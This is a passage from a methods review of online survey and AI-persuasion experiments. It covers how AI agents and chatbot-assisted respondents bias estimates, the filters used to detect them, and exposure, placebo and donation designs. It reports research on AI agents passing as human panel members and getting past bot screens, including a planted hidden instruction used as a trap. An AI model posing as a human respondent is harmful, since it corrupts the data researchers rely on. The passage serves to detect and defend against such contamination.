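Rothschild and colleagues reply that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying in a panel undetected. An agent in a panel would need a credible identity and account history, and would have to avoid patterns that become visible across many surveys. Nobody in this debate has shown an agent doing that at scale. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood and Frederick for not publishing their full survey and analysis, and argue that the 4.4% estimate is probably too high because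 there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick used established ways of discouraging AI use.

Commercial interests affect this dispute. Gordon, one of the researchers behind the reply, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. Both also worked on the 10-platform study. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's article, rejected the reply. The reply's complaint that Westwood withheld the code is only partly fair. Westwood published the code for the analyses and for generating answers, but held back the scripts that enter answers into a live survey, to prevent misuse. An outsider would need those scripts to test how well the agent gets past a panel's defences.

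The available counts support Rothschild and colleagues' narrower claim about agents in well-run panels. Zhang and colleagues, who used their own tests, could not clearly distinguish Prolific's members from people they had watched take the survey. The argument about the 4.4% is weaker, because Asher and colleagues found twice that rate in studies that did try to discourage outside help. The reply also gives no reason to trust attention checks again as proof that a respondent is human. Retraction Watch quotes Gordon as saying the situation is hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

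### What AI answers do to the estimated effect

The simplest case is a share *b* of respondents in each group whose answers do not depend on assignment. They might be scripted bots clicking at random, or people who paste the final question into a chatbot without mentioning the message they have just read. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average outcomes of everyone else in the treatment and control groups, and let *m* be the average of the unresponsive answers. The group averages are then

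treatment: (1 − b)μ₁ + bm

control: (1 − b)μ₀ + bm

If a share *b* of answers is unaffected by the message and averages *m* in both groups, subtracting the control mean from the treatment mean removes *bm* and leaves (1 − b)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is (1 − b) times the true effect. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the effect's square, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − b)². If 10% of answers are unaffected, an effect of 0.40 SD becomes 0.36 SD and the study needs 1/0.81 = 1.23 times as many people.

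| Share of unresponsive answers | The petition example's 3-point effect becomes | Extra participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 points | 2% |
| 4.4% | 2.87 points | 9% |
| 10% | 2.70 points | 23% |
| 41% | 1.77 points | 187% |

The figures in the last column hold only if the AI answers do not change the variance of the outcome. They may increase it, because the people Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 SD. If 10% of answers average 0.75 SD above the rest, the variance rises by about 5% and the study needs 30% more people instead of 23%. In simulations, Asher and colleagues found that undetected cheating at the level they observed could increase the required sample by up to 30%.

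AI answers that don't change with the treatment are a bigger problem for opinion polls than for experiments. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in major US polls of about 1,600 people. In an experiment, random assignment would spread those respondents across both groups, and their shared bias would largely cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test for AI, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

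The cancellation fails if the AI reacts to the treatment. Write τ for the effect on humans and A for the effect on AI respondents. The experiment then measures

(1 − b)τ + bA

which is larger than τ whenever A is. Westwood tested this with an existing experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. Human participants in an earlier replication supported a strike on a non-democracy more often than one on a democracy, by 50% to 41%. The agent did so by 57% to 23%, and it correctly guessed the purpose of the study in more than 84% of trials. If 5% of the sample had been such agents, the 9-point effect would have appeared as about 10.3 points. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exaggerated the expected result by only 3 percentage points, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the topic.

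In Westwood and Frederick's projection, as Sehgal and colleagues report it, 4.4% contamination inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. For so small a share of AI answers to cause that error, the AI result must exceed the human one by about 52 points (0.044 × 52 ≈ 2.3). A gap that large is possible for some questions, but researchers shouldn't treat it as typical.

If a participant in a chatbot experiment were an AI agent that reacted to the messages, one language model would be trying to persuade another. The result would partly measure how easily models persuade each other, which may differ from how easily they persuade people.

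The treatment may also change how many people turn to AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer tasks, so a long persuasive chat might prompt more of it than a short control text. (Xu and Malkin found no such pattern when they doubled the length of their survey, but with only 50 people in each version they could easily have missed one.) If the shares are b₁ in the treatment group and b₀ in the control group, and the people who turn to AI would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the measured effect is

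(1 − b₁)τ + (b₁ − b₀)(m − μ₀).

Suppose 4% of the treatment group and 1% of the control group in the petition example let AI decide whether to sign, and the AI signs half the time. The appeal's effect on people who decide for themselves contributes 0.96 × 3 = 2.9 points, and the difference in AI use between the groups adds 0.03 × (50 − 14) = 1.1 points. The researcher would find a 4-point effect instead of a 3-point one, even though the appeal didn't change the AI's answers.

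### How well the filters work

Identity checks apply to accounts, so they have no error rate that we can compare with those of other filters. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show a government ID and match it with a selfie. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) describes "bank-grade" verification at Prolific, where Bradley is chief executive. These checks make it hard for one person to run hundreds of agents, but Westwood points out that they do not guarantee that the verified person completes the survey.

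CAPTCHA-type screens are meant to block software when it reaches the survey. They are cheap and rarely inconvenience humans, but they can miss a lot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prolific study that used several filters on roughly 1,000 people. Only 0.2% failed a tick-box CAPTCHA, while 2.7% got a low score from reCAPTCHA v3. Sixteen people (1.6%) followed a hidden instruction to include the word "hazelnut", but only two of them had a low reCAPTCHA score. The filters may have caught different kinds of AI use, or some flags may have been wrong. A few participants passed every filter but submitted identical nonsense.

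Keystroke records performed best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their typing measure flagged every agent that worked alone, except the one whose designer knew the tests, and none of the 211 people. It works less well when a human does some of the typing. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so treating any copying or pasting as proof of AI use would remove many people who had not used AI. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for repeated pasting of longer text from outside the survey.

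Text classifiers score how likely an answer is to be AI-written, based on its text. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six of them on real answers from before chatbots were common and on AI-written versions. When the AI had answered each question from scratch, the best classifiers gave a randomly chosen AI response a higher score than a randomly chosen human one 79% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When an agent imitated a particular person throughout the survey, most classifiers did little better than chance. Wang and colleagues improved on this by looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as unusually even lengths, but their method still missed most agents.

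| Filter | Humans wrongly flagged | AI responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Typing patterns (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 of 211 | None from ordinary agents working alone; 37% from Atlas with human help |
| Five tests together (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.4% | None from ordinary agents working alone; 33% from Atlas with human help |
| Prolific's agent detector (Retraction Watch) | 0 of 124 | 0 of 125 |
| Best existing text classifiers, on agents imitating a person (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | 88% |
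| Patterns across answers, on the same agents (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | 72% |

Vendors' accuracy figures can mislead when few answers are AI-written. Prolific reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that its text classifier is right 98.7% of the time when it flags an answer, and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of authentic answers. Both can be true only if at least about 31% of the answers in the test were AI-written. If just 1% are, as in the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 1,000 answers would include 10 written by AI and about six false alarms. Even if the classifier caught all 10, only about 63% of its flags would be correct.

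Researchers can also try to prevent AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number they flagged for using it fell from four in 50 to none, though a difference that small could be chance (p = 0.12). Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or uninformative, such as "yes". Participants have little financial reason to obey a ban. In studies that explicitly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions for which researchers had already decided whether to pay, and the researchers had paid for all of them.

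### Filtering before and after assignment

Even an accurate filter can bias an experiment if the researcher applies it after the treatment, because the filter still makes some mistakes and the treatment can influence them. Removing every agent launched at the start of the survey, and nobody else, would be harmless at any stage, because participants launched those agents before being assigned to a group.

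This is a particular danger when a text classifier is applied to the participant's side of a persuasive chat, because those messages are post-treatment variables. Suppose participants in the petition trial talk with a chatbot, and its appeal persuades nobody. In the treatment group, the classifier wrongly flags the long, polished messages of 100 keen supporters as AI-written, and 40 of those supporters would have signed. It flags nobody in the control group, where participants write short messages about recycling. After the exclusions, 240 of 1,900 people (12.6%) sign in the treatment group, compared with 14% in the control group, so the appeal appears to discourage people from signing.

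The same classifier is safe to use on an answer that participants wrote before assignment. An open question about their general interests could supply that answer and would also let the researcher record keystrokes. Bot screens are also safe before assignment. Prolific's agent detector, however, monitors behaviour across every question in a study, so its result can depend on what a participant did during or after the treatment. A researcher who wants to use it for exclusions could run it on a separate survey first.

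Researchers can also safely exclude panel members based on their records from earlier studies. This could be very effective because a small number of people account for most AI assistance. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs across studies to find them. However, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, warns in a literature review that strict exclusion rules can remove real people who are prone to lapses of attention.

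If AI use begins after assignment, the researcher can keep all respondents and calculate how much it could change the result. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the effect on humans as (measured effect − bA) / (1 − b), if the share of AI respondents is the same in both groups. Suppose the petition trial measures an effect of 3 points and 1% of respondents are AI. If the AI respondents ignore the appeal, the effect on humans is 3.03 points. If they react as strongly as Westwood's agent did to the question about military strikes, with a 34-point effect, the effect on humans is 2.7 points. With 9% AI respondents, the same two assumptions give 3.3 points and roughly zero. The estimate of roughly zero is very pessimistic, since the 9% that Asher and colleagues found were mostly or entirely people getting help with their writing, and few of them are likely to have let the AI decide whether to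 sign.

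## Estimating the effect on people who saw the message

Even in a sample with no bots, some participants never open the message. The intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate includes them, so it understates the message's effect on people who read it, but dropping them biases the comparison. Researchers can avoid both problems by dividing the ITT estimate by the share of people assigned the message who opened it, or by giving the control group a placebo that looks identical until opened and comparing only the people who open either one. Both methods require a record of who opened what.

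### Measuring exposure

A survey website can log whether a page loaded, how long it stayed open and how far down someone scrolled, and a chat window can count messages. None of this proves that anyone read the text. People can leave a page open without reading it, or scroll to the bottom only to find the "next" button. Typing to a chatbot is better evidence of attention, but a participant can keep replying "ok" without reading what the chatbot wrote.

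The researcher also has to decide how much contact with the message counts as exposure. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave people either an AI-written article or a conversation with a chatbot. They counted chatbot users as engaged if they sent at least three messages, and article readers if they spent at least five seconds on each assigned page. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 20 words in five seconds, so an engaged reader may have read only one sentence per page, while an engaged chatbot user had at least a short conversation.

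Asking people whether they remember a message is the weakest measure. Jerit, Barabas and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulated vs. Measured*, randomly chose which of 296 students would read a news story about job growth, then asked about two days later whether they recalled seeing information on the subject. Some students who had read the story said no, and some who had not read it said yes, apparently because they inferred the answer from their general interest in news. Reminding students of the survey they had taken on campus did not make their answers more accurate. (Without that reminder, the question covered everything they had seen in the past few days, so some of the apparently false reports may have been true.)

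Factual questions are not much better at identifying readers. At the follow-up, 51% of students who had read the story knew which region had the fastest job growth, compared with 27% of those who had not. A researcher who relied on this question would miss about half of the readers and wrongly include more than a quarter of the non-readers.

These errors matter more when they are related to the outcome. In *The Exaggerated Effects of Advertising on Turnout* (2008), Vavreck showed a random subset of about 1,500 Americans an advert on their own televisions that encouraged them to vote. The true effect, based on assignment and official voting records, differed greatly from the estimate based on recall. According to Jerit and colleagues, people who wrongly reported seeing the advert also tended to overstate their political participation, and both errors occurred among people with a strong sense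 of civic duty. A petition study that relied on recall could have the same problem, since keen supporters may be more likely both to sign and to believe they read the appeal.

### Dividing by the exposure rate

Let *p* be the share of people who read the appeal if the researcher offers it to them. If the appeal does nothing to the rest, the average effect across everyone assigned to treatment is

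ITT = *p* × CACE + (1 − *p*) × 0.

Dividing both sides by *p* gives CACE = ITT / *p*. In the petition example, the CACE is 3 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points. The researcher doesn't need to know which members of the control group would have read the appeal, because the calculation uses only group averages and random assignment ensures that such people make up about 60% of that group too.

Sometimes people in the control group also see the message. The researcher then divides the difference in average outcomes between the groups by the difference in their exposure rates. If 60% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group saw the message, the divisor is 0.5. The result estimates the average effect on people who see the message only if they are assigned to the treatment group. Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, applies this calculation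 to campaigns that send volunteers to knock on voters' doors, since many voters aren't home. Velez and colleagues use it in their eight-week experiment.

The standard error has to be divided by the same number. In the petition example, it rises from 1.14 to 1.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 8.7 around the estimate of 5. The evidence that the appeal works is no stronger than before, because the estimate and its standard error have grown by the same factor. This shortcut treats the 60% as exact, although it is an estimate. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, checked the shortcut on six voter-turnout experiments and found that it understated the variance by an average of only 0.6%.

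### When the division gives the wrong answer

The calculation needs an intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate based on the original random assignment, so people must stay in their assigned groups even if they don't receive the intended message. If the chatbot fails to load for some of the treatment group and the researcher gives them the neutral text instead, they should still count as unexposed members of the treatment group.

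The calculation also assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through exposure. This is often doubtful for online messages, because people can absorb part of a message without meeting the researcher's definition of having seen it. Suppose the appeal in the petition example also loads for 400 of the 800 skippers, who click past it without reading a word. Of the 1,200 readers, 900 scroll to the end, while the other 300 stop early but have read enough to be persuaded just as often. The ITT is still 3 points, but the researcher could divide it by any of the following shares:

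| What counts as exposure | Share of treatment group | ITT divided by share | Real average effect on that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page loaded | 80% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| The person read some of it | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| The person scrolled to the end | 45% | 6.7 | 5 |

A loose threshold gives a smaller effect, but that effect is the correct average for the larger group. A strict threshold exaggerates the effect, because signatures from people who stopped halfway are counted as if they came from people who finished the text. When in doubt, counting too many people as exposed is therefore safer than counting too few.

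Defining exposure as passing a manipulation check is particularly risky. Aronow and colleagues point out that a treatment can affect people who fail the check, so dividing the ITT by the difference in pass rates may not give a valid estimate. For example, someone may forget which charity a chatbot mentioned and still become more willing to donate.

People who see none of the text may also react to being offered it. If the title alone raised signing by 1 point among people who skipped the text, the ITT would be 3.4 points, and dividing it by 0.6 would give 5.7 instead of 5. An invitation to talk to an AI about politics could have the opposite effect by annoying people who never start the conversation.

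Finally, the calculation assumes that being assigned to the message doesn't put anyone off seeing it. This is true if the control group has no access to the message, as in the petition example. It is less certain if the researcher encourages people to use a chatbot that is open to everyone. Suppose the encouragement persuades 50% of people to use the chatbot but puts off another 10% who would otherwise have used it. If using the chatbot raises signing by 5 points in the larger group and 9 points in the smaller one, the ITT is 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.6 points. The exposure rates differ by 40 percentage points, so the division gives 4 points, which is lower than the effect on either group.

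### The placebo design

Nickerson also describes a design that identifies the people in the control group who would have received the message. Volunteers visit both groups, encouraging one group to vote and talking to the other about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researcher then compares only the people in each group who answered the door.

In the online version, both groups might see the same button labelled "Read a short text". The website records the click, then shows the appeal to the treatment group and the neutral text to the control group. In the petition example, 1,200 people in each group click. Of these, 25% in the treatment group and 20% in the control group sign, so the estimate is again 5 points.

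Although this is an exposed-only analysis, it is valid because people decide whether to click before they see anything that differs between the groups. Assignment can't influence that decision, so the people who click are comparable across groups. The researcher could also randomize people after they click, which would give the same comparison and leave less room for mistakes.

Nickerson lists three conditions for the design to work. The same kinds of people must accept the real message and the placebo, the placebo must not affect the outcome, and the same kinds of people must drop out of each group. These conditions can conflict. For example, a researcher studying political documentaries could show the control group a romantic comedy. The comedy is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but different kinds of people would probably watch it to the end. Another political documentary might keep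 the same audience but could change their views.

Online, small differences between the two texts can invalidate the design. The texts need the same title and preview, and they should load equally fast. Suppose the neutral text loads slowly, 200 of the 1,200 people who clicked on it give up, and 5% of those 200 sign. If the researcher counts only people whose text appeared, 230 of the remaining 1,000 controls sign (23%), and the apparent effect of the appeal falls from 5 points to 2. Counting everyone who clicked avoids this problem.

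A chatbot's first message can make the groups differ, because someone who would stay to talk about recycling may leave after reading "Let's talk about nuclear disarmament". The researcher should therefore count people as exposed when they press "start", or when they reply to an opening greeting that is the same for everyone. Some of them will leave before the chatbot makes its case, so the estimate will be the effect of starting the conversation, not of finishing it.

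Broockman and colleagues followed this principle in Los Angeles, where volunteers went door to door to talk about abortion or, in the placebo group, recycling. The volunteers identified each voter and recorded the contact before beginning either conversation. The voters had already completed an online survey, which lets researchers check whether the people reached in the two groups had similar opinions at the start.

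### When a placebo is more precise

If *N* is the total number of people assigned, half to each group, *A* is the share who open what they are offered, and σ² is the variance of the outcome, Broockman and colleagues give these approximate variances for the two estimates:

ITT divided by exposure: 4σ² / (*N A*²)

Placebo design: 4σ² / (*N A*)

The placebo design has a smaller variance whenever some people don't open the message, because it leaves them out, and their behaviour adds noise but no information about the effect. If only 20% open it, dividing the overall effect by the share who opened the message gives a standard error about 2.2 times as large as the placebo design's (1 / √0.2).

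In the petition example, the standard error is 1.7 points with the placebo design and 1.9 with the division. The formulas give a lower figure for the placebo design, about 1.5, because they assume that the outcome varies as much among readers as among everyone. Here it varies more among readers, because they sign more often than skippers.

A voter-turnout campaign in Denver shows how much a placebo can help when few people are reached. Volunteers spoke to 283 people about voting and 273 about recycling, the placebo. In the voting group, 48% voted, compared with 39% in the recycling group, a difference of 9 points with a standard error of 4. Volunteers reached only 5% of the people assigned to hear about voting, and Nickerson calculates that dividing the ITT by this contact rate would have given a standard error of 18 points. Even with the placebo, the 95% confidence interval runs from about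 1 to 17 points, so the campaign probably worked, but its effect might have been tiny or very large.

In door-to-door work, a placebo can cost more than it is worth, because volunteers have to make visits that serve only as a comparison. If an uncontacted control group would cost nothing, the placebo design is cheaper for the same precision only when volunteers reach fewer than half of the people they try. This rule hardly applies to online panels, where researchers already pay the control group to take part and a neutral text costs almost nothing to show. To use a placebo, most panel experiments would only need to make the persuasive and neutral texts look the same until someone opens them.

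### An election experiment that measured engagement

Linegar and colleagues tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. Shortly before the 2024 US election, they recruited registered voters from YouGov's online panel and assigned about nine in ten to a chatbot and the rest to articles. The AI refuted rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls with the treatment group, and discussed plans for voting and laws that stop people with criminal convictions from voting with the control group. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

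The researchers used the intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate as their main result. When they repeated the analysis with only the people who had engaged, all four main estimates became stronger. They attribute this to removing people who had hardly seen the material.

The rule for engagement was the same in both groups, but the control group met it more often. Among people assigned to a chatbot, 71% of the control group sent at least three messages, compared with 67% of the treatment group (p = 0.0009). The gap was largest among Republicans, at 71% in the control group and 64% in the treatment group. Before the experiment, Republicans believed the rumours more than others did, so some may have left because the chatbot was contradicting them.

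That could happen because the rule counts messages sent after the two conversations start to differ. The chatbot introduces itself, asks whether the person is willing to discuss the topic, and then presents the first rumour. By the time someone sends a third message, they probably know what the conversation is about. The analysis of engaged people is therefore not a true placebo comparison, even though the control group had a placebo conversation.

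Dividing the ITT by the exposure rate gives a useful comparison. The sample sizes suggest that nearly everyone assigned to an article met the five-second rule. If so, about 71% of the treatment group engaged.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Everyone analysed (ITT) | Only people who engaged | ITT divided by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in rumours, straight after | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
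| Belief in rumours, after the election | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Confidence in the national election, straight after | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Confidence in the national election, after it | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

If the material had no effect on people who barely engaged, removing them should make each effect about 41% larger. The immediate effect on rumours grew by 45%, close to that figure, but the other three grew by only 9% to 13%. Within individual parties, four of the 12 estimates became slightly weaker.

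These differences could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors among engaged people range from 0.05 to 0.09. Alternatively, people who sent one or two messages may have learned something from the chatbot's replies, or different people may have stayed in each group. The rise in the estimates is consistent with all of these explanations. It also adds little to the evidence that prebunking works, because selective engagement can make an estimate grow even when a message has no effect.

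To estimate roughly how much selection could matter, suppose prebunking drove some people away from the chatbot but encouraged nobody to stay. About 6% of the engaged chatbot users in the control group would then not have engaged if they had been assigned to the treatment group. Selection could produce the whole −0.46 effect only if these people believed the rumours over 7 points more strongly than the other engaged controls, after adjusting for party and earlier beliefs. This is hardly credible on a 10-point scale. But a gap of 2 or 3 points would be enough to explain the increase from −0.32 to −0.46.

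The ITT estimate in this study is limited because a third of the 8,093 people randomised are missing from the analysis. Completion was 67.9% in the control group and 66.3% in the treatment group. The Lee bounds on the immediate change in rumour belief are −0.48 and −0.14, so dropout probably doesn't explain the effect, but the bounds don't correct for differences in engagement.

### Why longer exposure can look more persuasive

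Researchers with detailed logs may want to know whether people who read for longer, or exchange more messages with a chatbot, are persuaded more. These dose-response comparisons have the same problem as comparing readers with skippers, because participants choose how long to read and how many messages to exchange.

For example, suppose half the readers in each group of the petition example spend a long time on the text and half read it quickly:

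| Readers | Sign after the neutral text | Sign after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (600 per group) | 180 (30%) | 210 (35%) |
| Quick (600 per group) | 60 (10%) | 90 (15%) |

Slow readers are 20 points more likely to sign than fast readers, whether they read the appeal or the neutral text. The appeal adds 5 points for both slow and fast readers, so the 20-point gap exists because slow readers were more likely to sign in the first place.

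Even with a control group, comparing slow readers can be misleading. If an absorbing appeal makes some quick readers slow down, the slow readers in the two groups will be different kinds of people. With chatbots, how persuaded people are can also affect how long they talk. Someone who agrees after two messages may stop, while someone who still disagrees may argue for ten, so longer conversations could appear less persuasive even if every extra message helps.

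Researchers can test whether a larger dose works better by randomising the message limit, for instance by allowing some participants three messages and others ten. They should compare everyone assigned to each limit, including people who stop early. This measures the effect of allowing a longer conversation, but not what would happen if everyone used all ten messages.

### Choosing which effect to report

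The ITT is the best measure of a policy's impact when people in the study are about as likely to see the message as people outside it. This is rarely true of paid panels. If 60% of panel members open an appeal but only 10% of people would open it in their own inbox, a campaign manager could multiply the 5-point effect on readers by 0.1 and predict a gain of half a point. That assumes people who open it in their own inbox respond like the panel's readers, which the experiment can't test. Inbox readers may be more interested in the cause, and they aren't being paid to read the appeal.

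The effect on people who receive the message, preferably estimated with a placebo design, is the better measure of how persuasive the message itself is. It still doesn't measure how the message would affect people who chose not to open it.

AI models are harder to compare because one may keep people talking longer than another. Suppose model A engages 60% of its participants and has an ITT of 3 points, while model B engages 40% and has an ITT of 2.4 points. Dividing each ITT by the engagement rate gives 5 points for A and 6 for B. But A persuades more people overall, and B's higher figure may only mean that the 40% it engaged were easier to persuade. To compare the models fairly, a researcher can wait until participants press "start", randomly assign them to one of the models or a neutral chat, and keep everyone in the analysis however soon they leave.

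## Paid panel experiments that measure behaviour

When a study pays people to talk with a chatbot, nearly all of them do, so the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is almost the same as the effect on people who received the message. It is harder to tell whether these conversations change what people do. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. A referee objected that the study had not directly measured real behaviour such as turnout or donations. Overlapping teams from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities have since measured signatures and donations.

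### The petition experiments

The petition study described in the first section consists of two experiments, which Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran in September 2025 and March 2026. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people on Prolific. Each experiment used eight real petitions from organisations such as the Electoral Reform Society and the Woodland Trust. Both experiments compared persuasive chats with neutral ones and counted only completed signatures.

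In the first experiment, the persuasive models gave information about the petition or the organisation behind it, or followed one of 200 randomly generated prompts. In the second, they used one of eight strategies from research on persuasion, such as helping people plan when and how to act, or asking them to imagine regretting doing nothing.

| Effect of the persuasive chat, compared with the neutral chat | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
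|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points (about 8p) | – |
| Clicks in a task that raised money | +2.3 clicks | – |

With samples this large, the 95% confidence intervals for signing can extend at most about 3 points either way, so chance cannot explain these effects. The reason the second effect was so much larger is less clear. Better strategies explain part of the difference, since a prompt that combined all of them raised signing by 23.7 points. But the effect of the prompt to give information about the issue, which was used in both experiments, also rose from about 12 points to 16.2. The second experiment used newer models and replaced two of the petitions, and either change could have contributed.

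The clicking result is the weakest. Participants could click up to 100 times, and each click raised 3p for the organisation. The chat increased the amount raised by about 7p per person, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Losing an eighth of the sample would by itself have raised the p-value only from 0.015 to about 0.02, so the chat probably either had an unusually large effect for that petition or appeared to by chance.

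The researchers had told the models to seek signatures rather than donations or clicks, which may be why the effects on donations and clicks were small. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4. Among those who received £2 or £4, the chat raised donations by 12p, which is 4% of their average bonus if the two amounts were equally common.

### Could exclusions explain the effect?

After assignment, 4.0% of participants in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second left without a recorded outcome. If dropout was equally common in the treatment and control groups, counting the dropouts as non-signers would lower the two effects slightly, to 12.3 and 19.1 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence that dropout differed between models or persuasion strategies.

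The researchers also excluded 73 people from the first experiment and 66 from the second for failing an attention check. These exclusions could bias the result only if the check came after randomisation. The paper's main text does not specify when participants answered it, but the participant counts list the failures among people already randomised.

There were too few excluded people to matter much. If the same share of each group was excluded, the effects would fall only to 11.8 and 18.9 points even if none of those excluded from the treatment group would have signed and all of those excluded from the control group would have. In the first experiment, the effect would fall by at most 4.4 points even if all 73 excluded people had been in the control group and would have signed.

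Bots are also an unlikely explanation. Nobody counted from randomisation onwards had failed the Cloudflare bot screen, so the researchers probably applied it before randomisation. Some AI agents may have passed the screen. But to produce the whole 12.8-point effect, they would have to make up at least 12.8% of the sample, even if they always signed after the persuasive chat and never after the neutral one. Less than half that share of Prolific members failed any of Zhang and colleagues' five tests for AI.

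### Counting everyone when an action has several steps

Signing took several steps, and the chat affects who reaches the signing page. Comparing only the people who reached that page therefore gives a biased estimate of whether the chat makes people more likely to finish.

Suppose the signing page in the petition example records these numbers:

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 2,000 | 2,000 |
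| Reached the signing page | 400 | 600 |
| Signed | 280 | 340 |
| Signed, as a share of everyone assigned | 14% | 17% |
| Signed, as a share of those who reached the page | 70% | 57% |

The appeal brought another 200 people to the page, and 60 of them signed. Most of the 200 were less committed than the 400 who would have come anyway, so the signing rate among people who reached the page was 13 points lower with the appeal, even though it made nobody less likely to sign.

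Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, describes the same mistake in studies of discrimination where researchers send the same request under different names and compare the replies. In one experiment, election officials received an email asking what the sender needed to do to vote. They answered 70.5% of emails from non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names.

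Counting every unanswered email as "not friendly" keeps all the officials in the comparison. Measured this way, emails from Latino names received friendly answers 6.1 percentage points less often than emails from white names (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.5). When Coppock compared only the emails that got a reply, the gap was 3.5 points and not statistically significant. That comparison may be misleading because the officials who replied to Latino names may have been friendlier than those who replied to white names.

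The second figure measures something slightly different, because it combines the chance of getting a reply with the tone of the reply. The effect on tone alone is defined only for officials who would reply to either name, and Coppock could establish only that it lay between −66 and +65 points. For a petition, the researcher usually wants the combined measure, since a half-completed form is no use to the campaign.

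Researchers can still compare the groups fairly at each step if they always divide by everyone assigned. In the petition example, the appeal raised the share of people who reached the page from 20% to 30%, and the share who signed from 14% to 17%. Most of the extra visitors left without signing, which might prompt the campaign to shorten the form.

### AI against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people on Prolific. Participants chatted by text and were not told whether their partner was human. (The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-written text.)

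The first three experiments measured attitudes towards ten British policies. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary panel members moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses for doing well. After further coaching they reached 9.7 points, though that improvement could be due to chance.

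The fourth experiment measured real donations to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain what individual donations achieve. After the chat, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

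| Comparison | Difference in average donation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI v. neutral chat | 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p) |
| Canvassers v. neutral chat | 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p) |
| AI v. canvassers | 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p) |

The AI group had 1,528 participants and the canvasser group had 1,019, but the neutral chat had only 341, so the comparison between AI and canvassers is the most precise. The AI's effect is much larger than the 8p in the first petition experiment, probably in part because this time the AI asked for money.

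Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also divide the result into two parts. People who talked with the AI were 6.0 percentage points more likely to give something, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average than the canvassers' donors did. The first figure compares everyone, but the second compares only donors, which repeats the mistake in the audit experiments. The 12.9p understates the AI's effect on people who would have donated to either persuader if the AI also persuaded reluctant people who gave a few pence each, and overstates it if the AI also persuaded generous people whom the canvassers would not have. The 14.7p avoids this problem because it includes everyone who gave nothing.

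The analysis leaves out people who were never matched with a partner, which happened more often to those assigned to a human because a canvasser had to be free. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem with human advisers, but they moved the unmatched people to the AI group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that neither the difference in matching nor the longer wait for a human changed the AI's advantage. Among people who found a partner, 3.5% gave no donation answer, with no sign of a difference between groups.

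In September 2026, about four and a half months after the chat, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked them to choose again. People who had talked with the AI gave only 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser (95% confidence interval −2.2p to 5.0p), and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect compared with the neutral chat. This fading matters little to a charity making a single appeal, because it has already received the donations, but it suggests that one conversation does not turn people into regular donors.

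### The benchmark for attitudes

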